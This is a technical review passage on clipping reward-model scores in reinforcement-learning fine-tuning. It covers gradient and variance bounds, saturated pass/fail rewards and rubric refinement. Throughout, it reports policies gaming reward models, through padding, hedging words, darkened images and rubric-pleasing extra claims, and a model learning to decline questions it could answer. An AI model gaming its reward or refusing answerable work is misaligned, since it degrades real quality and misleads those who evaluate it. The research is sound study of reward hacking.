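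*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) more directly isolates the effect of dividing by the group's standard deviation, using language-model agents that rarely succeed at long tasks. When every attempt in a group fails, the rewards differ only by small amounts of auxiliary reward, and GRPO magnifies those differences. The study compared ordinary GRPO with a version that only subtracts the mean, and found that training was catastrophic with the division and harmless without it. These groups were tied at the bottom of the scale, but the same arithmetic applies to ties at the top.

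Amplified differences may also cause exploitation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) train policies that generate images, using reward models that give very similar scores to similar images. They call the result an "illusory advantage" because the gradient is divided by the standard deviation of the scores, so trivial gaps in score lead to large updates. Under one reward model, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. Another reward model led to oversaturated colours. Training improved when the team replaced the scores with each image's win rate against the others in its group. The original scores had no ceiling, however, so the policy could keep increasing its reward by making images darker. Under a ceiling, a trivial feature increases the reward only until the outputs that have it reach the ceiling.

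### Reward variance and the speed of learning

The examples so far each cover a single group of samples. Two papers prove more general results about the average gradient, meaning the gradient an algorithm would get from infinitely many samples.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, consider one prompt and a reward between −1 and 1 (any bounded range works after rescaling). The length of the gradient is then at most

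6 · L · γ · STD^(2/3).

L is the output length in tokens, γ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the numbers from which the network computes its next-token probabilities, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own outputs. If STD becomes 1,000 times smaller, the largest possible gradient becomes 100 times smaller.

The bound doesn't depend on the average reward, so the gradient is just as small for a prompt on which every output is equally bad as for one on which every output is at the ceiling. The gradient is small because of the softmax function, which turns the network's numbers into probabilities and makes unlikely outputs slow to change. Moving probability among the likely outputs barely changes the average reward because their rewards are nearly equal, and a rare output with a much better reward has too little probability to contribute much to the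 gradient.

A companion result covers PPO if the critic predicts the average reward exactly. The same bound applies to PPO's gradient at the start of each round of updates. Later in the round, the bound loosens by an amount that depends on how far the policy has moved since the round began.

To see whether flat gradients matter in practice, the team trained two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on the seven datasets in the GRUE benchmark. Three of the datasets contained many prompts whose rewards were low on average and barely varied. On two of these, NarrativeQA and ToTTo, the spread in a prompt's reward before training correlated with how much reinforcement learning changed that reward (0.48 and 0.46). The correlation was much weaker for supervised training on correct answers (0.05 and 0.16).

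Poor exploration could also explain this, since a policy can't learn from good outputs it never samples. The team therefore built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the exact gradient. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on examples with a low spread of rewards, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum.

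On NarrativeQA, the default settings reached an average training reward of 0.101. The team tried the usual remedies of higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and an added entropy bonus, and all of them did worse. A round of supervised training beforehand raised the reward to 0.537 by moving the policy to a region where rewards differ. This remedy is less promising at a ceiling, where the policy already earns the maximum reward and better outputs would earn no more.

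The second paper turns the bound on the gradient into a bound on time. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, ask how long training must run before the average of some reward rises by a given amount. They prove that the time is at least a constant multiplied by

(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average runs over all training prompts and the variance is that of the initial policy's outputs. The constant depends on the size of the desired gain, the KL coefficient, the output length and the network's sensitivity to its parameters. The proof assumes exact gradients, infinitely small steps, a softmax policy and rewards between −1 and 1, and it holds with or without a KL penalty. A small gradient alone would not have been enough for the proof, because the gradient might grow quickly once training started. The team rules this out by showing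 that the higher derivatives are small as well.

In the eight-output example, the ceiling reduces the variance about 4,600-fold, from 4.99 to 0.0011. If every prompt had outputs like these, the minimum training time would rise about 17-fold, the cube root of that reduction, and the 2023 bound on the gradient would fall about 17-fold. Both results apply to training that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

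The 2025 bound limits how quickly any reward can grow, including rewards that training never uses. This covers true quality and the share of outputs that are exploits, which is the average of a reward that is 1 for an exploit and 0 for anything else. Without a KL penalty, the bound can be applied from any point in training by treating the current policy as the starting policy. So once nearly all outputs tie at the ceiling, idealised training can't quickly improve the policy or make it more exploitative. The bound doesn't cover the effects of sampling noise or of dividing by a tiny standard deviation.

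The 2025 paper's experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a strong reward model, ArmoRM, standing in for true quality. The team trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's own scores without changing their order. The sixth ranked every pair of outputs correctly, but its variance was only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the other five. The team then trained policies with RLOO, which compares each output's score with the average score of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

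The squeezed reward model raised true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. After one epoch, the correlation between a reward model's variance and the gain in true quality was 0.83. Over longer training, the gains from the imperfect reward models levelled off sooner than those from ArmoRM and sometimes reversed through reward hacking. High variance therefore speeds up learning of whatever outputs the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. A hard ceiling is more drastic than the squeezing in this experiment because it also erases the order of the outputs above it.

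In principle, multiplying all rewards by a constant restores the variance. The team warns that it also multiplies the sampling noise, which may dominate when the true gradient is tiny. In preliminary tests, rescaling did not change the trends.

### Saturation under pass/fail rewards

Researchers have studied saturation most closely in mathematics and coding, where a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation of its reward is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is 50%, 0.22 at 95% and 0.10 at 99%. Once most outputs reach the ceiling c, a capped score is close to a pass/fail reward in which an output passes if it scores at least c. The group with seven outputs at the ceiling and one below it has the same advantages as a group with seven passes and one failure.

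*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives GRPO's update for pass/fail rewards as the group's standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average gradient direction of the passes and that of the failures. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the multiplier is the standard deviation squared. As the success rate rises from 50% to 99%, the multiplier therefore falls by a factor of 5 with the division and 25 without it.

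*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during a run that trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. The model's accuracy on a set of olympiad problems peaked at 46.3% at step 750 and fell to 43.0% by step 1,090. The zero-advantage share includes groups in which every answer was wrong, but the paper attributes the rise to more groups getting every answer right as the model improved.

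In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on saturated problems. They had the model attempt each of 7,500 problems 128 times and selected the 2,147 on which it failed between one and seven times. Ordinary training on these raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 40.7%. The team then had the model continue a failed attempt at each problem from a point where its chance of reaching the correct answer was close to 50%. Training this way raised the average to 44.5%, slightly more than training on the same number of new problems of medium difficulty.

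The problems could still provide a training signal, but ordinary sampling rarely produced it. A similar method could find outputs that score below a reward model's ceiling, but it could not recover differences between outputs whose original scores were above the ceiling, because clipping gives them all the same reward.

*Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to break the ties, using only problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. The most consistent method was to ask the model for wrong solutions and put two of them in each group. This raised the average score across eight benchmarks from 28.9 with ordinary GRPO to 31.5 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 38.7 to 41.2 for a 4-billion-parameter model. Adding a reward model's score as a tie-breaker helped less, with averages of 29.6 and 40.2.

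Adding imaginary zero rewards to each group when computing the mean and standard deviation gives every correct answer the same positive advantage. With this change, the smaller model improved, but the larger one dropped to 32.9 with two zeros and 35.9 with three, well below ordinary GRPO. A larger update doesn't reliably help if it contains no information about which outputs are better.

A flat reward can also keep a policy stuck on a suboptimal outcome. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that as the probability of one outcome approaches 1, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the total probability of the others, even if one of them has a higher reward. In a maze task, the reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0.4 for retreating to an easily reached safe square. Policies trained with GRPO and RLOO soon retreated every time and stopped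 solving mazes, and entropy bonuses did not help.

### What still moves the policy

A policy whose outputs all tie at the ceiling still changes, because the KL penalty moves it back towards the reference policy. In PPO code that subtracts the penalty from each score after capping, tied outputs still have different totals. Suppose β is 0.05 and two outputs score at the ceiling, one of them 1,000 times as likely as under the reference policy and the other 10 times. Their penalties are 0.35 and 0.12, so training shifts probability from the first to the second. If the first is an exploit that early training made more likely, the penalty can reverse some of that increase once the scores tie. GRPO usually keeps the penalty as a separate term in the loss, which has a similar effect but doesn't change the advantages. In both cases, the policy keeps moving towards the reference until outputs below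 the ceiling become common enough for the reward to counteract the penalty.

Other terms in the objective can also drive training once scores tie at the ceiling. An entropy bonus makes the policy more random until some outputs score below the ceiling. A length penalty favours the shortest of the tied outputs. If the code subtracts this penalty before GRPO normalises the scores, even a difference of 0.01 points becomes a full-size advantage, because nothing else in the group varies. The original GRPO loss also averages over each output's tokens, so among outputs with the same positive advantage, it reinforces each token more strongly in shorter outputs.

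In PPO, the critic's errors also affect training. If the critic predicts 4.5 and every output earns 5, each gets an advantage of +0.5, much as with the imaginary zeros that Yang and colleagues added. The resulting updates cancel out on average, but each batch makes the outputs it happened to sample more likely, so the policy drifts at random. PPO usually also includes the critic's predictions for later tokens in the advantage. If the critic wrongly predicts more reward after a confident opening, for example, it can steer the policy towards confident openings even though every finished output scores the same.

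*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) compared these forces in language-model agents that solve puzzles and other tasks. It sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and split the gradient into a part from the reward and a part from the KL and entropy terms. The reward part grew steadily with variance. The KL and entropy part was the same size in every group, so it dominated where variance was low. The agents' reasoning stayed fluent and varied but depended less and less on the prompt, a failure the paper calls template collapse.

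In a test of the cause, agents trained only on the quarter of prompts with the highest reward variance performed best, and performance fell steadily with each lower quarter. Dropping low-variance prompts from each update raised success in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9% under PPO, but in some other settings it made little difference or slightly reduced success. Much of the low variance in these tasks came from repeated failure, not from a ceiling, but the gradient depends on the spread of rewards in the same way in both cases.

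The optimiser can amplify the gradients that remain after the reward signal fades. Most of these experiments use Adam or a close relative, which divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Razin and colleagues (2023) point out that this doesn't restore the signal from a few saturated prompts in a varied batch, because the other prompts still determine the direction of the update. If nearly every prompt saturates, the reward gradients shrink together and Adam scales up what remains. The policy can then keep taking steps of nearly the usual size in directions set by the KL penalty, the other added terms and noise.

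## What is lost when scores above the ceiling are discarded

A ceiling of 5 gives the same reward to an output that scored 7 and one that scored 12. What is lost depends on why the scores differed. If the higher score marked an excellent answer and the lower one a good answer, the policy loses a useful training signal. If the output that scored 12 was an exploit, the ceiling helps by removing its extra reward. If the two answers were equally good, nothing is lost. Research supports a pessimistic view of such ties, in which the order of the very best outputs matters more than the rest of the reward model's ranking. Research also supports an optimistic view, in which reward models often score equally good answers differently and policies learn to exploit the difference.

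### Errors among the highest scores

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much errors at different points on the reward model's scale damage the optimal uncapped policy.

They assume that the true quality of the reference policy's outputs is uniform between 0 and 1. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because quality can simply mean rank: an output of quality 0.9 beats 90% of the reference policy's outputs. A policy's average quality is then its win rate, the chance that one of its outputs beats one from the reference policy. A function f turns true quality into the reward model's score. The theorem requires the scores to be uniform between 0 and 1 as well, so f can reorder outputs but can't stretch the scale or create ties. Under these assumptions,

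win rate = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(s) · e^(s/β) ds / (β · (e^(1/β) − 1)),

where f⁻¹(s) is the true quality of the outputs that receive score s. The KL divergence from the reference policy depends only on β, and for small β it is close to log(1/β) − 1. Errors therefore change how good the policy is without changing how far it moves.

The factor e^(s/β) gives high scores most of the weight. At a KL of 2.3 nats, where β is about 0.037, scores above 0.9 carry 93% of the weight and the lower half of the scale carries about one part in 800,000. A reward model can therefore put the outputs in the lower half in the wrong order with no visible effect, as long as it gives none of them a high score.

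Zhang and colleagues plotted win rate against KL for several patterns of reward model error. When the reward model reverses the order of the best outputs, the policy looks acceptable at small KL, but its win rate collapses as KL grows. When the reward model ranks only the top 10% correctly and misgrades the rest, the win rate still approaches the ideal curve at moderate KL. When it ranks the top 40% correctly, the win rate comes close to the ideal even with the least favourable ordering of the rest.

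The theorem describes the optimal policy, and real training may stop well short of it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a simplified softmax policy that follows exact gradients, errors on sufficiently improbable outputs barely affect training over a limited time. The longer the training, the rarer the outputs must be for this guarantee to hold. A one-in-a-million exploit is rare in this sense, even if the optimal policy would produce little else, but the top tenth of outputs is not, since a group of eight samples contains at least one of them 57% of the time.

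Shang and colleagues also describe reward errors that help learning. A policy can get stuck on mediocre outputs that start out more likely than the best ones, much as the agents in the maze task did, so scoring those outputs too low can speed up learning. A low ceiling has the opposite effect because it gives mediocre outputs the same score as the best ones.

### The price of a tie

We can use the uniform model to calculate the loss from a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling ties exactly the top tenth of outputs and the reward model ranks everything below it correctly. The theorem doesn't apply because tied scores are not uniform, so we use the earlier result for capped scores as β approaches 0. In that limit, the best policy is the reference policy restricted to the top tenth, at a KL of log 10, or 2.3 nats. Its quality is uniform between 0.9 and 1, so its win rate is 0.950.

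For a fair comparison, an uncapped policy should have the same KL as the capped one. Setting log(1/β) − 1 equal to log 10 gives 1/β = 10e ≈ 27.2, so β is about 0.037. Let g = 1 − s be the distance of an output's score s from the top of the scale. Under the optimal policy, g is almost exactly exponentially distributed with mean 0.037. If the reward model ranks every output correctly, quality is 1 − g, and the win rate is 1 − 0.037 = 0.963.

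Now suppose that the reward model ranks the top tenth in reverse. An output with a score above 0.9 then has quality 0.9 + g, so the highest score goes to an output of quality 0.9. The policy picks outputs from this group with probability 1 − e^(−2.72) = 0.934. Within the group g averages 0.030, so quality averages 0.930. The remaining 6.6% of its outputs average 0.9 − 0.037 = 0.863. The win rate is

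0.934 × 0.930 + 0.066 × 0.863 ≈ 0.925.

If the reward model instead orders the top tenth at random, quality within the group averages 0.950, and the same sum gives 0.944. The last column of the table shows the limit as β approaches 0.

| Reward model's treatment of the top tenth | Win rate at 2.3 nats | Win rate under unlimited pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 0.963 | 1.00 |
| Tied by a ceiling | 0.950 | 0.95 |
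| Random order | 0.944 | 0.95 |
| Reverse order | 0.925 | 0.90 |

At a KL of 2.3 nats, the ceiling loses 1.3 percentage points if the reward model ordered the responses above it correctly, and gains 2.5 if it ordered them backwards. Capping is also slightly better than not capping when the order is random, because the uncapped policy uses part of its KL on preferences that don't improve quality. If the reward model orders the top tenth correctly on some prompts and backwards on the others, leaving the scores uncapped is better only when the order is correct on more than 65% of prompts. Under unlimited optimization pressure, the break-even point is 50%.

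These figures compare policies at equal KL. With β fixed at 0.037, the capped policy moves only 1.72 nats from the reference and has a win rate of 0.927, because the ceiling also weakens the reward relative to the KL penalty. Part of the apparent performance loss from adding a ceiling without retuning β therefore comes from weaker optimization, which a smaller β can correct.

The reversed ranking is a mild error, since every output in the top tenth still beats 90% of what the reference policy writes. Exploits can be much worse. Suppose the reward model gives its highest scores, those above 0.99, to the worst 1% of outputs, and its lowest scores to the best 1%. At 2.3 nats, 24% of the uncapped policy's outputs come from the worst 1%, and its win rate drops to 0.728. With the ceiling, these outputs make up only a tenth of the tied group, and the win rate is 0.851. Under unlimited pressure,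 the capped policy's win rate stays at 0.851, while the uncapped policy's falls to about 0.01.

### Rubrics that separate strong answers

Zhang and colleagues used rubrics to test how much the top of the scale matters. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for a particular prompt. A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. The reward therefore has a ceiling of 1, and good answers can also tie below it if they meet the same criteria.

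One of their medical prompts describes a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a clot in a large vein behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. The team then showed GPT-4.1 the two answers and the rubric and asked it to rewrite the rubric to better separate strong answers. The criteria in the new version included urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Under the new rubric, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

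The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on rubrics refined in different ways, and GPT-4.1 compared the trained policies' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family. On health prompts, the policy trained on unrefined rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons. Refining each rubric with one pair of good answers raised the win rate to 22.4%, while using one pair of great answers raised it to 26.5%. Four rounds of refinement with great answers from a varied set of leading models raised it to 34.4%. On finance prompts, the win rate rose from 37.2% with unrefined rubrics to 49.6% with the most refined ones. In longer runs, policies trained on unrefined or once-refined rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics declined later.

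Refinement also raised the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1's preferences, from 40.3% to 47.9% for pairs of strong answers and from 66.2% to 69.8% for pairs of weaker ones. The figures for strong answers are below 50% partly because the team counted ties as errors. The gain on strong answers could therefore come from breaking ties, correcting wrong orders, or both.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the winners, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's preferences. The team used one model for both roles to rule out disagreement between rubric writer and judge as a factor. HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria from experts, offers a partial check. Scores on it rose from 0.300 to 0.351, compared with 0.304 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the policy's own answers. Adding answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the Bradley–Terry model's training data raised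 the win rate from 26.8% to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score unchanged, which suggests that the extra data taught the reward model surface features that a judge favors.

Finer criteria can also reward the wrong differences between answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a later study also from Scale AI, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science rubrics with a strong grader. Judges who saw the rubrics preferred the trained policy, but judges who didn't see them preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less factually accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content, so a policy could raise its score by adding claims.

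*RuACT* (2026) measures more directly how often tied answers differ in quality. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and checked 122,768 prompt-criterion pairs. In 35.7% of them, every sampled answer met the criterion, so the criterion contributed nothing to the advantages. A separate language-model judge then scored answers on each of these criteria using a finer scale and found some difference in 71% of cases. That figure includes differences of any size, and the judge may be inconsistent, so it doesn't show that answers differed in important ways in 71% of ties.

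To recover these differences, *RuACT* split criteria that every answer met into up to three narrower ones each, dividing the original weight among them. Agreement between the reward and an independent judge rose from 57.7% to 60.8%. It fell to 53.6% when the team shuffled the verdicts on the narrower criteria, so the verdicts carried information. Training with the split criteria raised the average over four benchmarks from 56.5% to 57.3% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 45.0% to 47.0% for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. These gains came from new judgements about the tied answers, whereas removing a ceiling from an ordinary reward model only restores its old scores.

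### Different scores for equally good answers

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the original scores should not have differed. Real reward models often give different scores to outputs of equal quality. The theorem in *Chasing the Tail* excludes this problem because its f gives all such outputs the same score.

Viswanathan and colleagues asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, a question with several correct answers. Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah at −19.3, although both had won titles. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap means people would prefer the first answer at odds of about 66 million to one. Farah's doubles partner, Juan Sebastián Cabal, scored −15.4 for winning the same title. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scored −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score.

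A ceiling fixes only part of this. A ceiling of −15.4 would tie Djokovic with Cabal but leave Farah below Sock. Lowering it to −19.3 would tie Farah with the other winners, but also with Sock.

The paper measures the two kinds of mistake separately. Let u be an answer's true usefulness, r its score, and ε a tolerance below which a gap in scores counts as a tie. For two answers a and b to the same prompt,

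discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given u(a) > u(b)),

specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given u(a) = u(b)).

Discriminative ability is the chance that the better of two answers gets a clearly higher score. Specificity is the chance that two equally good answers get nearly the same score, and its complement is called oversensitivity. On the Wimbledon question, with a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 83% and a specificity of 25%.

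A reward model can rank every better answer above every worse one and still be oversensitive. Suppose that answers are either right or wrong, that right ones score s points higher on average, and that each score also has a random deviation of up to s/2 in either direction. The deviations never put a wrong answer above a right one, but two right answers almost never get exactly the same score. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that no tolerance makes the average of the two measures exceed 5/6. Replacing scores above the midpoint between the two groups with 1 and scores below it with 0 makes both measures perfect. A ceiling at the midpoint would give all the right answers the same score but leave the deviations among the wrong ones.

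Clipping also reduces the variance of the scores, and Razin and colleagues found that a policy learns slowly from a reward model with little variance. According to Viswanathan and colleagues, variance between better and worse answers helps, but variance between equally good answers teaches the policy to pursue quirks. They treat quality as a small number of distinct levels, arguing that people can perceive only so many differences. *Chasing the Tail* treats it as a continuous scale, on which no two outputs are exactly equal. If the whole top tenth of outputs belonged to one level, giving them all the same score would not reduce quality.

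### Grouping scores by their uncertainty

Nobody knows the true levels in advance, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them from the reward model's uncertainty. Their method, reward clustering, scores each answer four times with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network's units on each pass. The spread of the four scores shows how much an answer's score depends on details of the network. The method treats scores as normally distributed with that spread and calculates the probability that two answers' scores lie within Δ of each other. It groups answers so that this probability exceeds a threshold for every pair within a group. For the two Skywork models, Δ was 10 points and the threshold was 80%. Each answer's reward is the rank of its group, a whole number.

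Clustering can merge scores anywhere on the scale, not only at the top as a ceiling does. An answer with an exceptional score still gets its own group, so clustering doesn't stop an exploit that the reward model scores far above everything else. It does limit the exploit's lead, because adjacent groups always differ by 1, whatever the gap in raw scores.

The first test used the Ties prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025). Each of the 102 prompts has several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Viswanathan and colleagues treated all correct answers as equally good and all wrong ones as equally bad, rescaled the scores for each prompt, and counted differences of up to 0.10 as ties. They compared clustering with other treatments, including clipping the 20% of scores in the tails. Each cell below gives discriminative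 ability followed by specificity, both in per cent.

| Reward model | Raw scores | Clipped | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 / 42.4 | 99.0 / 44.2 | 97.4 / 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 / 45.2 | 98.0 / 43.4 | 96.0 / 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 / 41.4 | 92.9 / 33.9 | 82.6 / 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 / 35.4 | 93.0 / 33.1 | 85.4 / 56.0 |

Clipping raised specificity for one reward model and lowered it for the other three, most of all for GRM. One likely reason is that clipping narrows the range of scores for a prompt, so after rescaling, the unchanged differences in the middle make up a larger share of that range. A fixed ceiling in a training run works differently, so these figures don't predict its effect. They do suggest that much of the oversensitivity lies between ordinary scores, where clipping the tails can't remove it.

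Clustering raised specificity for every reward model but reduced discriminative ability, slightly for Skywork and substantially for GRM. The benchmark's original scoring is less favourable to clustering because Malik and colleagues give 60% of the weight to whether every correct answer outscores every wrong one, so a single tie between a correct and a wrong answer fails that part. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. Clustering reduced the combined score for Skywork V1 from 80.2 to 69.8, while clipping left it almost unchanged at 80.4.

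In the second test, Viswanathan and colleagues used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on raw and clustered scores from the four reward models, at two strengths of KL penalty. They evaluated it on two mathematics benchmarks and one instruction-following benchmark. Clustering did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the researchers count the other 14 as ties. The largest gains came with the weaker reward models. On MATH, the model scored 47.2 before this training. With the stronger penalty, training on raw ArmoRM scores reduced that to 20.8, while training on clustered scores reduced it only to 45.1.

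The claim that clustering never did significantly worse covers a case where the average MATH score fell from 51.6 to 33.4, with Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty. The difference wasn't significant because one of the three runs failed completely, answering the examples in the prompt instead of the question, which made the standard deviation 28.3. The team attributes the failure to a problem that also affected training on raw scores. They also acknowledge that merging scores may slow learning and lower the best performance a model can reach.

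None of these 24 comparisons included clipping. The team trained with clipped scores only in a separate experiment with a planted preference for hedging words. The results of that experiment depended on how strong the preference was.

### Reliability above the ceiling

The choice of prompts explains part of the disagreement. For one of their general training sets, Zhang and colleagues excluded creative writing and kept prompts for which some answers are objectively better. The Ties prompts were designed to have several equally good answers. A fixed ceiling gives the same score to any two answers that score above it, whether they are two colours of the rainbow or two diagnoses that differ in an important detail.

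Evidence on how well reward models rank strong answers is thin, but it suggests that they do so much less reliably than standard benchmarks imply. The best model in the table published with RewardBench 2 averages 84.1%, mostly on tasks where it has to pick the one acceptable answer out of four and the other three contain a definite fault. On *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on more varied preferences, the strongest model picked the best of four answers only 49% of the time, against 25% for guessing. These answers don't all come from the top of the scale, so the result is only a rough guide to what happens above a ceiling. A more direct test would be to have people choose between outputs that both score above the proposed ceiling and count how often they prefer the one with the higher score.

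Such a check is valid only for the policy that wrote the outputs. In another experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues used a weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, and tracked the criteria it newly credited during training. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these credits at the start of medical training and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. A weak reward model may therefore rank the best outputs fairly well at the start of training but much worse once the policy has learned to exploit the model's mistakes. The same ceiling would then discard fewer real distinctions and more errors.

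## Exploits that pay at or below the ceiling

A ceiling c changes the reward only for outputs whose raw score exceeds c. An output that reaches the ceiling through padding or flattery still receives the full c points, and a trick that raises an output's score from 2 to 4 under a ceiling of 5 still adds 2 points to the reward. Exploitation can therefore shift from rare outputs with extreme scores to common outputs with high scores. How far it shifts depends on how easily a policy can reach the ceiling without writing well.

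### Padding that reaches the ceiling

Suppose the reference policy in the earlier example also pads some of its answers. For a given prompt, 70% of its outputs are ordinary answers that score 1, 20% are mediocre answers that score 3 because they are long, 9.9% are good answers that also score 3, and 0.1% are extreme exploits that score 10.

Without a ceiling and with β = 1, the best policy writes the extreme exploit 74% of the time and padded answers 13% of the time. A ceiling of 3 cuts the extreme exploit to 0.25%, but padded answers rise to 51% and good ones only to 25%. As β approaches 0, the policy writes only outputs that score at the ceiling, in their original proportions. Those outputs originally made up 30% of the total, and padded answers made up 20%, so padded answers end up as two thirds of the policy's output.

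The ceiling still helps, but less than it did without padded answers. If padded answers have a true value of 1, the same as ordinary ones, the capped policy's true average in this limit is 1.66, compared with 1.20 for the reference policy and 0 for the uncapped policy, which writes only the extreme exploit. Without padded answers, the same ceiling gave a policy with 99% good answers and a true average of 2.97.

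Padded and good answers score equally even before clipping, so the ceiling doesn't cause their two-to-one ratio. If their raw scores differ, the level of the ceiling matters a great deal. The table gives the policy's output as β approaches 0.

| Raw scores | Ceiling of 3 | Ceiling of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Padded 3, good 3 | 67% padded, 33% good | 100% extreme exploit |
| Padded 3, good 4 | 67% padded, 33% good | 99% good, 1% extreme exploit |
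| Padded 4, good 3 | 67% padded, 33% good | 99.5% padded, 0.5% extreme exploit |

In the second row, the reward model scores good answers above padded ones, and the lower ceiling removes that difference. The lower ceiling helps in the third row, where the reward model scores padded answers higher, because it limits the damage from that error. Choosing between the two ceilings requires knowing which row describes the reward model.

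When training uses small samples, padding also appears sooner than extreme exploits do. In this example, a group of eight outputs contains at least one padded answer 83% of the time, at least one good answer 57% of the time, and an extreme exploit less than 1% of the time.

Padding may also have an advantage that the formula for the best policy leaves out. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. Padding works in much the same way on many prompts, while a good answer needs different content for each one.

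An experiment on refusals shows that a single habit can spread widely. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer factual questions or decline. Correct answers earned 1 point, wrong answers lost points and declining earned 0. The training mix had enough hard questions that answering every question lost points on average.

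On 500 easier questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the team forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, the team removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. The model had learned to decline hard questions, where declining earned more reward, and then also declined easier ones, where answering would have earned more. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed in the same way and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. These runs had no reward model and no ceiling, but they make it plausible that padding learned on some prompts would spread to others.

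Real reward models have many such biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on them. They also found that scores were biased by the order in which answers appear and towards the styles of particular language models. A policy can gain reward by exploiting any of these biases without reaching an extreme score.

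### When a spurious feature fills the room

The padded answers were a separate kind of output. A reward model can also add points for a spurious feature to an otherwise sensible score. Write the raw score as q + s, where q is the part that reflects quality and s is the part that comes from the feature. The policy then earns

min(q + s, c).

If the reward is capped at c and a spurious feature adds s points, an output needs only c − s points of quality to get the full reward, and more quality doesn't raise it. With a ceiling of 5, an output without the feature needs 5 points of quality. If the feature adds 2 points, the output needs 3, and if it adds 5, the output needs none. An output that scores above the ceiling before clipping can also lose some quality without losing reward, whereas without the cap any loss of quality would lower its reward.

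Suppose an answer earns 4 points for being correct and S points for hedging with words like "possibly" and "maybe". The reference policy is correct 25% of the time and hedges 20% of the time, independently of whether it is correct. The table gives the best policy at β = 1, with no ceiling and with a ceiling of 4.

| Points for hedging | Correct, no ceiling | Hedged, no ceiling | Correct, ceiling 4 | Hedged, ceiling 4 |
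|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 40% | 93% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 83% | 79% | 33% |
| 4 | 95% | 93% | 61% | 49% |

The 4-point ceiling always reduces hedging. When hedging earns 1 point, the ceiling barely reduces accuracy, because a hedged answer still gains 3 of the 4 points for being correct. When hedging earns 4 points, a hedged wrong answer is already at the ceiling and would gain nothing from being correct. Without a ceiling, the policy hedges nearly all the time but is still correct 95% of the time, because being correct always adds the full 4 points.

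Whether clipping improves the policy in this case depends on whether a correct answer full of "possibly" is better than a wrong one. The calculation also assumes that hedging doesn't make answers less correct, which is often false when a task has strict requirements on wording or length.

### The hedging-word experiment

Viswanathan and colleagues, whose work on oversensitive reward models is discussed in the previous section, ran a training experiment with two goals. The main goal was a policy that follows the instructions in its prompts, which were precise enough for a program to check. The secondary goal, which they planted, was to use hedging words and avoid intensifiers such as "very" and "absolutely".

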